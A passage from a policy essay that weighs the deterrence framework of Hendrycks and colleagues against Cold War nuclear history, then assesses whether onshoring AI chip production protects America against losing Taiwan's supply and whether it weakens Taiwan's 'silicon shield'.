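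The table applies these figures to two states with 1,000 missiles each, all in silos.

| Attacker's missiles | Warheads aimed at each silo | Missiles the attacker uses | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead, 50% chance | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Three warheads, 50% chance | 2 | 667 | 250 | 333 |
| Three warheads, 94% chance | 2 | 667 | 4 | 333 |

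The attacker disarms itself in the first case, but in the last it nearly disarms its victim and keeps a third of its own force. A real attack would go worse for the attacker, since missiles fail, early explosions can disable later warheads, and the victim might launch before the attack lands. Both superpowers also kept many weapons outside silos.

Some official estimates nonetheless suggested that an American first strike could destroy much of the Soviet nuclear force. Brendan Green, a political scientist who worked through thousands of declassified documents on American nuclear policy, discusses these estimates with his reviewers in *Roundtable XXIII-11* by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021). A 1972 National Security Council analysis found that, with improvements to the Minuteman missile, an attack might leave only 35 Soviet intercontinental missiles. In 1976, State Department officials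 thought that by the mid-1980s, with the new MX missile, an American first strike could destroy nearly 90 percent of all Soviet strategic warheads. They called this "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike".

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, dispute the assumption that submarines made such calculations irrelevant by being impossible to find. They argue that the United States developed substantial means of tracking both submarines and mobile land-based missiles, and that most analysts have underrated its success. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, recounts the evidence, which includes a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, listening arrays towed behind ships, and the interception of Soviet signals by the Navy, the National Security Agency and satellites. A former senior intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in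 the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal".

That is one anonymous recollection, and no one ever tested it. Ross admires the research but expects sceptics to object to how often the argument depends on words such as "likely" and "could have". Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers assembled by Talmadge and colleagues, accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than outside experts knew at the time, but points out that they were most vulnerable while Soviet land-based missiles were still very likely to survive. By the time the silos were at risk, Moscow had better submarines and was starting to deploy mobile missiles, though perhaps too few. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how technologies for hiding and hunting "coevolve".

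The most open challenge to mutual vulnerability was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme that followed Ronald Reagan's March 1983 speech on making nuclear weapons obsolete. It never produced a working shield, and in 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society judged that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide one. SDI still delayed limits on existing nuclear weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and a tentative agreement on very deep nuclear cuts collapsed. The following year, Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on restricting SDI.

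### Did the stalemate hold regardless?

By the late 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other even if the other struck first. Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and others concluded that nuclear weapons had fundamentally changed international politics, a view known as the theory of the nuclear revolution. Jervis held that mutual assured destruction was a fact regardless of government policy. In this view, neither side needed more than a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, and if one side built more, the other could ignore it. Waltz called strategic arms races "pointless".

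The race continued anyway, which many supporters of the theory blamed on domestic pressures, especially from the armed services and arms manufacturers. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013), for instance, argue that the American triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines grew out of competition between the services, which found strategic reasons for it afterwards.

Green argues instead in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders sought nuclear advantage deliberately and had sensible reasons to. As Talmadge and colleagues summarize his argument, a force that can survive an attack today may not survive one in ten years, so even a state that only wants to deter must keep investing. A rival that doubts its future ability to retaliate has to divert money to protecting its forces, and may also become more cautious or make political concessions. The stronger competitor can gain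 all this without escaping the stalemate. Each state therefore competes where its economy and political system give it an edge. The United States was better at technology and the Soviet Union at producing large numbers of weapons, so on this reading Washington used the arms control agreements of the 1970s partly to compete, by capping numbers while it pressed ahead with accuracy and submarine tracking.

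Green also finds little evidence that generals forced the policy on presidents. He notes that under Carter, the Air Force was willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets if it could keep the B-1 bomber.

Glaser objects that destroying only part of the Soviet arsenal was worth very little. Even a 90 percent loss would have left the Soviet Union with hundreds of warheads in the mid-1980s, enough to kill tens of millions of people, and no dispute between the superpowers was worth that. He concedes that nuclear revolution theory needs some revision if Moscow had good reason to doubt its future deterrent. But Green himself agrees that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War. Fiona Cunningham adds that the documents do not show American leaders explaining how a larger or more accurate arsenal would help them in a crisis while their own cities remained vulnerable.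 Perkovich complains in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (2021) that Green attacked a straw man.

Jervis and Glaser seem to make the stronger case on whether the stalemate held, but Green is more convincing on how governments behave during a stalemate, which matters more for MAIM. If leaders who could already destroy each other still spent decades seeking an advantage, then mutual assured destruction restrained the use of nuclear weapons far more than the race to build them. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, mainly because of MIRVs.

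China complicates this conclusion. For most of the Cold War it kept a small nuclear force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. Cunningham suggests a book about its nuclear strategy might be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. Green admits he cannot explain the case, though he thinks China's recent build-up fits his theory. He says the theory will have failed for China if Beijing stops well short of assured destruction. China is the country most likely to face the United States under MAIM, and its past restraint is some reason to hope it might accept mutual vulnerability, but its current expansion makes that restraint a less reliable guide.

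In his review, Marc Trachtenberg infers from Green's account that if effort and money can shift the nuclear balance, political competition turns into economic competition, which gives the richer side an advantage. He thinks this probably made the late Cold War safer than a pure contest of nerve would have been. It partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues by giving competitiveness a real role in deciding who prevails, but it also means that economic strength was never wholly separate from efforts to weaken the other side's deterrent.

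### Conflict beneath a stable balance

A stalemate in nuclear weapons can make smaller conflicts more likely, an effect that later writers named the stability-instability paradox. Glenn Snyder set out the reasoning in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. If both sides are sure that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each can fight a conventional war, or use a few small nuclear weapons, with less fear of full retaliation. Snyder also saw an argument for the opposite conclusion. If states are more willing to begin limited conflicts, more conflicts might escalate step by step, and fear of that escalation may deter states from starting them.

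The superpowers fought or supplied wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, but their armies never fought each other openly in Europe. Vipin Narang, writing in the symposium by Talmadge and colleagues, describes India as losing patience with its nuclear stalemate with Pakistan. After two decades of attacks by terrorists whom Pakistan sponsored, India may be considering weapons that could destroy Pakistan's nuclear force. If so, the violence that the stalemate allowed below the nuclear level would be undermining the stalemate itself.

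The paradox applies differently to MAIM. Cold War deterrence was meant to work without anyone carrying out the threat, and the smaller wars were a side effect. MAIM relies on espionage, and if necessary covert sabotage, to enforce its limits. A stable arrangement might therefore involve steady hacking and interference, and a state could use the same methods against a rival's ordinary AI businesses. Each attack would be minor compared with a nuclear war, but the victim would have to decide whether its rival was enforcing the bargain or seeking a commercial advantage.

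### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The Cold War shows that a superpower can tolerate being behind in wealth and technology. The Soviet Union lagged badly in computing but did not attack American computer companies to close the gap. This supports the authors' hope that rivals can live with unequal economic results, at least while each trusts its own means of survival.

The Cold War gives little reason to expect that governments will preserve a shared vulnerability once they have recognised it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that advanced AI could produce superweapons, including ways to find submarines, locate mobile missile launchers and stop retaliation. The United States worked on all three during the Cold War without AI. States that depend on mutual assured AI malfunction will probably also look for ways to protect their own projects from sabotage, such as hardening data centres, whatever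 they have agreed.

The ABM Treaty also shows that limits are easiest to keep when they cover things that are easy to observe. Missile defences needed large radars and fixed launch sites, which satellites could photograph. Missile accuracy was much harder to observe, and the American defence secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder. An agreement on AI would most resemble the treaty if it covered large, single-purpose installations, but most of what the competitiveness measures produce is not of that kind.

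The comparison between Cold War deterrence and deterrence over AI is weakest for chips. To turn its industrial strength into a first-strike capability, the United States had to develop warheads, test missiles in flight and build submarines, which took years and gave Soviet intelligence time to observe the work. In the early 1960s, the American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits the country made, many of them for Minuteman guidance computers. But the chip in a pocket calculator could not be used to attack a Soviet silo, whereas AI chips can be moved from commercial work to frontier training without any new hardware that a satellite could detect.

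For that reason, we can't learn much from Sematech or the offset strategy about how a rival would react to a rapid expansion of American chip production. Marshall's method would support such an expansion because America is strong in chips and China is weak, but it doesn't account for how easily Beijing could mistake the expansion for an attempt to build superintelligence.

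## Would making AI chips at home protect America from the loss of Taiwan's?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making AI chips domestically (onshoring), mainly as insurance. Taiwan makes almost all high-end AI chips, and they report that many analysts see a double-digit probability of a Chinese invasion within the next decade. An invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips. They think it would hurt China less, because China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the United States set aside in the entire CHIPS Act of 2022. The West could then lose its lead in AI, and China could gain a decisive one. They want governments to build chip factories at home and subsidize the higher costs. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, which spent heavily on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge as well as on designing the bomb at Los Alamos.

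The proposal's argument concerns an invasion, but a blockade could cause the same shortage. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade might force its fabs to stop. It might end within months, though, and leave the fabs intact, whereas an invasion could destroy them or give China control of them.

America depends on Taiwan for AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. Since late 2025 it has also made processors for Nvidia in Arizona, so Taiwan is no longer quite the only source. But the processors made in Arizona need further steps to become finished AI chips, and those steps still happen mostly in Asia.

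### From a design to a working server

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design their AI chips largely in the United States, and could continue to do so if Taiwan were lost. But engineers tailor each design to one manufacturer's process, and adapting it to another's can take a year or more.

A fab then prints the design onto silicon wafers, which are cut into individual dies. Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser circuits.

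An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mostly in South Korea, while Micron, an American company, makes its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan. South Korean production might continue after the loss of Taiwan, but SK Hynix gets the bottom layer of its newest stacks from TSMC.

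Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into a finished AI chip. TSMC's method, known as CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring. Larger packages are harder to make without a fault. 周 reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that TSMC now mass-produces packages more than five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that over 98 percent of them work. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, believes that no other company can do this yet, 张 reports in *台积电法说会*. Wei has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's dependence on TSMC for packaging suggests that he is roughly right.

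Finally, contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers. The largest manufacturers are Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which have plants in several countries. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans to build servers with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth. Assembly is the easiest manufacturing stage to move, because it doesn't need a fab's machinery or years of process research.

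| Stage | Main location | American position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Secure |
| Wafers | Taiwan | One TSMC fab working at 4nm, a second due in 2027; Intel producing mainly its own designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Plants under construction |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Little capacity outside Intel |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere | Growing, especially in Texas |

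### What has America paid for?

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. In late 2024 the Commerce Department awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung. Awards for packaging plants were much smaller, with up to $407 million for Amkor's in Arizona and up to $458 million for SK Hynix's in Indiana, which will package HBM. The Act also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. For a company building on TSMC's scale, the credit can be worth much more than the grant.

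In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining subsidies into a government stake of about 10 percent. Of the $8.9 billion involved, $5.7 billion came from unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The deal gave the government an interest in Intel's survival, but it paid for little new capacity because the government had already promised Intel the money.

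Intel began volume production with its 18A process in Arizona in October 2025, at first for its own processors. Samsung is building a chip factory in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to supply Tesla. Either company could eventually make AI chips for TSMC's customers, but only from designs adapted to its own process.

For the next few years, then, the insurance depends mainly on TSMC's site in Phoenix. The dates below come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and from reports of the company's October results, including *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (吳, 2026).

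| Arizona fab | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm | Working and profitable | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3nm | Built; TSMC is installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2nm and below | Machines due from September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth | 2nm and below | Site preparation | Later |

In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, and Wei attributed the change to pressure from American customers, Focus Taiwan reported. The company has also learned to build faster abroad. Its first Arizona fab took up to three years to build, but Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) puts the time for an overseas plant at four to five quarters now.

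Packaging is further behind. TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026. Amkor broke ground on its own plant in October 2025 and expected to begin production in early 2028. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, which makes it the nearest substitute. But Nvidia and AMD would have to redesign and test their packages before using it. Until one of these plants can package Nvidia's and AMD's chips, dies made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

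In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that the money would probably pay for at least four more plants, including some for packaging, and that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* estimates that the site could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC is also looking at sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a fab planned by Elon Musk's companies, on condition that TSMC runs it.

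A fall in demand for AI could postpone these plans. TSMC is also expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. 张 reports that it will build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six overseas. America will therefore make many more of its own chips by 2030 but may still get most of its supply from Taiwan.

### Tariffs and the trade deal with Taiwan

Donald Trump has relied more on tariffs than on grants. In December 2025 the Commerce Department told him that chip imports threatened national security, and a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips took effect on 15 January 2026, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). The tariff applies to logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, which covers AI chips but not laptops.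 But it exempts chips for American data centres, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). Most AI chips that America imports are for data centres, so the tariff currently gives their buyers little reason to prefer chips made in Arizona.

A Commerce Department report that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the department had not published it by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but a tariff large enough to bring chip production home would make American data centres more expensive before the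 domestic chips were ready. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

The January 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan uses the same approach. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in America, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The investment includes $100 billion that TSMC had already committed in 2025, as Hunnicutt reports in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*, and Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the total was based on companies' existing plans. In September 2026 Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

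In return, a company building an American fab may import 2.5 times its planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its actual American capacity afterwards. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, calculated that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be duty-free once 40 percent of its capacity was in America. Its allowance would then be 1.5 times 40 percent, or 60 percent of its total capacity, which is everything it would still make elsewhere. Lutnick has said he aims to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, and he has threatened a 100 percent tariff on companies that refuse to build there.

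The agreement does not settle how much pressure the tariffs will apply. In May, Cheng said that Washington had no timetable for wider chip tariffs and that her government would help companies negotiate their individual quotas, according to ANI's *Taiwan gets preferential treatment for chip exports to US under MOU*. The deal also cut the general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, but the Supreme Court struck down those tariffs in February.

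The administration has been rebuilding its tariffs under a different law. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) describes the first step, in July. On 25 November the government proposed a tariff of up to 15 percent on Taiwanese goods, or 25 percent if it judges Taiwan's commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment would be exempt. The exemption would spare TSMC an extra charge on the machines it brings to Arizona, but it also means the tariffs would not favour American chips.

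### How much more do American chips cost?

Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in America differ mainly in what they count. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association found that building and running a fab in America for ten years cost about 30 percent more than in Taiwan, largely because Asian governments gave more support. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer at TSMC's Arizona fab cost less than 10 percent more than in Taiwan. Most of the expense is machines, which cost about the same anywhere, and very little of it is labour. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that her company would pay between 5 and 20 percent more for chips from Arizona. Her figure is the most useful because it reflects what a customer expected to pay.

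Even the top of that range adds little to the price of an AI chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for about 65 such dies. If 60 percent of them work, the wafer yields 19 processors. At an assumed price of $18,000 a wafer, each processor contains about $950 of silicon, so a 20 percent premium adds about $190, or 0.6 percent of the price of a processor that sells for $30,000.

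Judging by TSMC's accounts, the extra cost of making chips overseas may be bearable. The company earned a gross margin of 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects its overseas fabs to lower this figure by 2 to 3 percentage points in the next few years and by 3 to 4 points later. By comparison, it expects the introduction of 2nm production to lower the margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of 2026 alone. But profits at its Arizona subsidiary have been erratic. They fell from 4.2 billion New Taiwan dollars in one quarter of 2025 to 41 million in the next, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025).

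Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are therefore right that subsidies can cover the difference, and for AI chips the buyers could probably cover it themselves. The main obstacle is the up-front investment. TechSpot puts the cost of a 2nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, and a company will spend that only if it expects years of demand. Subsidies can make the decision easier, but they can do little to shorten the wait for the first chips.

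### What if Taiwan's chips stopped coming?

Suppose America has 10 million AI chips installed and adds 6 million a year. After two years it will have 22 million. If Taiwan's supply stops and America can make 20 percent of its usual supply at home, it will add 1.2 million a year and have 12.4 million after two years. If it can make 20 percent of the wafers but package only 5 percent of the chips, it will add 300,000 a year and have 10.6 million. These figures are illustrative and ignore chips that wear out.

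The stock after two years, in millions, is 10 + 2 × 6 × s, where s is the smallest share that America can supply at any stage of production. The smallest share sets the limit because, for example, extra wafers don't add to the stock if there is nowhere to package them.

Nobody publishes the share of its AI chips that America could make from start to finish, but TSMC's plans give some idea of the limits. Hartware reports that about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2nm and below could be in America by 2030. That American capacity equals about 10 percent of everything TSMC makes today, according to a Financial Times estimate that The Decoder cites. The table applies these shares to the example. The last three rows are optimistic because they assume that packaging and memory keep pace.

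| Situation when Taiwan's supply stops | Usable domestic share | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026, with packaging still in Taiwan | Near 0% | About 10 million |
| Arizona's planned 2nm capacity, as a share of TSMC's current total | 10% | 11.2 million |
| Arizona's planned share of capacity at 2nm and below | 30% | 13.6 million |
| Lutnick's target | 40% | 14.8 million |

Even if Lutnick reached his target, America would lose 60 percent of the chips it had expected to add. Its existing 10 million chips would keep working, however, and China would need time to overtake a stock that size, so an invasion would not immediately give China a decisive advantage. The danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe grows the longer the interruption lasts.

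The table may also understate how many AI wafers America could make. TSMC's Arizona fabs make chips for phones and ordinary computers as well as AI, and in an emergency the government could order them to put AI first. When TSMC announced the first fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. At 19 processors a wafer, that is about 4.6 million processors a year, or three-quarters of the 6 million in the example. The true number would be lower, since TSMC could not switch every machine at once and other industries would need some of the chips. The first fab, which already makes Blackwell dies, could still in principle replace a large part of the lost wafers on its own, but packaging prevents it from doing so.

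The Arizona site also cannot yet make Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, because Nvidia designed it for a 3nm process that the site will not offer before the third quarter of 2027. If Taiwan's chips stopped coming before then, American buyers would have to go back a generation. Later improvements would be at risk too, because TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan. Wei says that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume. Without its Taiwanese engineers, TSMC might keep its American fabs running for years and still be unable to develop the next process.

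### Would stockpiles, allies or defence do better?

A stockpile of chips would help sooner than a new fab. In the example, packaging 5 percent of supply at home yields 600,000 chips over two years. The government could instead buy that many in advance for $18 billion, at $30,000 each, which is less than the cost of one 2nm fab. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and demand already exceeds what TSMC can package, so every stored chip is one a company could have been using. Storing unpackaged dies and memory would be cheaper, but America would still be short of plants to package them. A modest reserve of finished chips for the armed forces and essential services makes more sense than a reserve for the whole industry.

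Fabs in allied countries offer less protection than one might expect from their number. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes image sensors and its German one will serve carmakers and other industrial customers, so neither would help supply AI chips. A 3nm fab that TSMC plans to open in Japan in 2028 could. Samsung could also make AI processors in South Korea, where it has its own memory and packaging plants. But Japan and South Korea are close to Taiwan, and a war over the island could disrupt their shipping or involve them directly. Their fabs are therefore better protection against an earthquake in Taiwan or a short blockade than against a major war.

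Defending Taiwan, if it worked, would preserve far more of the chip supply than making chips at home. In the example, a 20 percent domestic share recovers a fifth of the chips that America would otherwise lose. This has the same expected benefit as reducing the probability of losing Taiwan by a fifth. Deterring an invasion would also spare Taiwan a war, which domestic production cannot do. But if the defence repelled an invasion without deterring it, the chip supply might still be lost, because fabs are delicate and need uninterrupted power. The United States has good reason to both defend Taiwan and make chips at home, provided that moving production to Arizona does not make Taiwan less safe.

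### How soon would the insurance pay out?

In late 2026 onshoring protects America very little, because the country can make a substantial number of AI dies but can turn few of them into finished chips. This should improve noticeably in 2028, when TSMC's 3nm fab should be well established and Amkor and SK Hynix plan to have their packaging plants working. Micron also expects its new Idaho fab to be producing memory by then. A delay in packaging or memory would delay finished chips even if TSMC's fabs were on schedule. Around 2030, if TSMC keeps to its plans and packaging capacity keeps pace, domestic supply might cover between a tenth and a third of what America would otherwise buy, and more if the government diverted wafers from other uses.

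A 10 percent chance of invasion over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year. America would therefore face a roughly 2 percent chance of losing Taiwan's chips in 2027 or 2028, when it would have little to replace them. The supply chain will also remain about as fragile as MAIM assumes during that time.

The cheapest way to improve America's protection against losing Taiwan's chips would be to build packaging plants faster. Amkor's entire Arizona project will cost about $7 billion, far less than a single 2nm fab, and TSMC spends only 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, masks and related work. The CHIPS Act gave Amkor less than a tenth of what it gave TSMC. That ratio is probably the first thing to change if Washington wants more than its existing stock of chips to rely on after losing Taiwan.

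## Does moving chipmaking to America make Taiwan less safe?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend onshoring because a war over Taiwan would cut off America's supply of AI chips. But if those chips help keep China from attacking, moving production could make the war more likely. The journalist Craig Addison gave this kind of protection its name. Addison (2000), in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan, and argued that an attack on it would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. He thought this protected Taiwan in two ways:

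- Chinese restraint: China's leaders would hesitate to wreck an industry that the world's computer makers relied on and that their own country was joining. Jiang Zemin, then president, had been minister of electronics, and his son was a partner in a Shanghai chip project with a Taiwanese businessman. Later writers put the point more simply: China needs Taiwan's chips, so a war would cut off its own supply.
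- American protection: the United States has never promised to fight for Taiwan, but Addison thought its dependence on Taiwanese hardware made intervention "highly probable". He compared this to the Gulf War, which he believed had more to do with oil than with protecting Kuwait.

A chip factory in Arizona mainly affects America's willingness to protect Taiwan, because it gives American companies another source of chips and leaves China's needs unchanged. It may also make China slightly less reluctant to invade, since countries that depend less on Taiwan might do less to punish an invasion.

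### Does China still need Taiwan's chips?

American export controls have probably weakened China's restraint toward Taiwan more than chipmaking in Arizona has. The United States barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020 and later stopped China from buying Nvidia's best processors. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a 2025 article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, points out that as a result, Huawei now gets AI chips from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, while American AI depends entirely on TSMC.

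China is still far from self-sufficient in chips. Its factories made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, according to *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021). *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says that China has plenty of capacity for older kinds of chip but remains constrained in several advanced ones. The Trump administration has also relaxed some of the export controls, and each Taiwanese-made processor that China can buy gives it a little more to lose.

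Chips, though, were probably never a major reason for China's restraint. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about McKinney and Harris's article, says that China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan and would probably lose that trade in a war. He considers the damage to its chip supply minor by comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if it were "a poor, agrarian society". If both are right, China holds back mostly because a war would be expensive and might fail, and moving chipmaking to Arizona does not change either of these much.

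Thompson proposes making China dependent on TSMC again by letting Huawei manufacture there and letting Chinese companies buy the best Nvidia chips. He would also tighten controls on chipmaking machines so that SMIC cannot catch up. This would protect Taiwan while America built its own supply, but it would also give China far more compute. Thompson admits that he finds parts of his plan distasteful or even dangerous. The trade is awkward for anyone worried about superintelligence, although a China with more compute might have less reason to fear an American monopoly.

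### Would America still defend Taiwan?

America would lose a great deal if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, cites a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report that forecast an 11 percent fall in American output in that case. The association represents companies that wanted subsidies, so its figure may be too high, but a fall half that size would still be a severe recession.

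A government can respond to that danger by defending Taiwan or by moving the fabs, and Lutnick talks mostly about moving them. "You can't have all semiconductor manufacturing 80 miles from China," he said, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). When the trade deal with Taiwan came out, he called Trump "the key to protecting their country" and said Taiwan therefore needed to keep Trump happy, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan Deal Fuels Semiconductor Growth in Ariz* (2026). If he meant it, Taiwan could lose more protection by refusing to build in Arizona than by agreeing to.

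America's interest in Taiwan is also older than its interest in chips. Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, nearly four decades before TSMC was founded. McKinney and Harris say that an invasion would end a successful democracy and strengthen China's position in East Asia at the expense of America and its allies. Those reasons to oppose an invasion would remain however many chips America made at home.

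Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry, that TSMC's American investment will draw the United States into a war. He says the investment may come to look like a large bribe, and that protecting fabs is no reason to fight a nuclear-armed China. He may well be right about how the investment will affect American interests over the next few years, because the Arizona fabs still rely on Taiwan for packaging and engineers. But this American stake in Taiwan will shrink as the fabs become more self-sufficient.

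### What does Taiwan insist on keeping?

Taiwan limits which processes its companies may take abroad. Its N-2 rule requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least two generations behind the technology the company has developed at home, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, an Indonesian version of a CNBC report. TSMC makes 2nm chips in Taiwan and 4nm chips in Arizona. Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the gap at four to five years and expects the silicon shield to hold until the end of the decade. TSMC also has its own reason to launch new processes at home, because its finance chief, Wendell Huang, says this means sending hundreds of engineers back and forth between its Taiwanese sites.

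Taiwan has also resisted American demands over how much chipmaking should move. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice-premier, said she had told Washington that Lutnick's target of moving 40 percent was "impossible", and that the industry's capacity at home would far exceed anything it built abroad. Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, said chipmakers needed only "a moderate global footprint".

The $100 billion that TSMC added to its American plans in July 2026 will help pay for several fabs at 2nm and beyond (Liu, 2026, *TSMC boosts US manufacturing as Taiwan chip designers wait on moving production*). Taiwan's government replied that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*). These positions are compatible because the N-2 rule only requires production abroad to stay two generations behind the most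 advanced process in Taiwan. TSMC plans to mass-produce a process called A14 in 2028, after another called A16. If Taiwan counts A16 as a full generation, 2nm production could move abroad in 2028 without breaking the rule.

The rule does less to protect Taiwan's lead in AI chips because Nvidia doesn't usually use TSMC's newest process. A fab two generations behind Taiwan's best can be only one generation behind in AI chips, as Arizona is with Blackwell. The rule also doesn't limit how many chips TSMC makes abroad. Hsu (2022) warned that Taiwan would lose its shield if TSMC diversified too far, but a rule about generations doesn't define how far is too far.

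### Should Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs?

McKinney and Harris propose a different way to use the fabs to deter China. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if America intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. Because a threat to defeat the invasion would be hard to believe, they would threaten to make a successful one ruinous. They call this the "broken nest" strategy, after a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

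Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, Taiwan would prepare to destroy TSMC's fabs, perhaps with a mechanism that worked automatically once an invasion was certain. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to the engineers. Taiwan would also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland, and America would organise an embargo on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris expect all this to halt China's high-tech industry in the middle of a war. They cite as a precedent Sweden's threat to wreck its iron mines to deter Germany in the Second World War. To reassure China, Washington would also state plainly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

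The proposal drew several objections:

- The punishment is too small. Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that the loss of the chip industry would matter little beside the economic damage of the war itself. Cliff agrees. He adds that unification is worth so much to China's leaders as a symbol that outsiders can't calculate what they would pay for it, though he thinks any extra cost helps deterrence a little.
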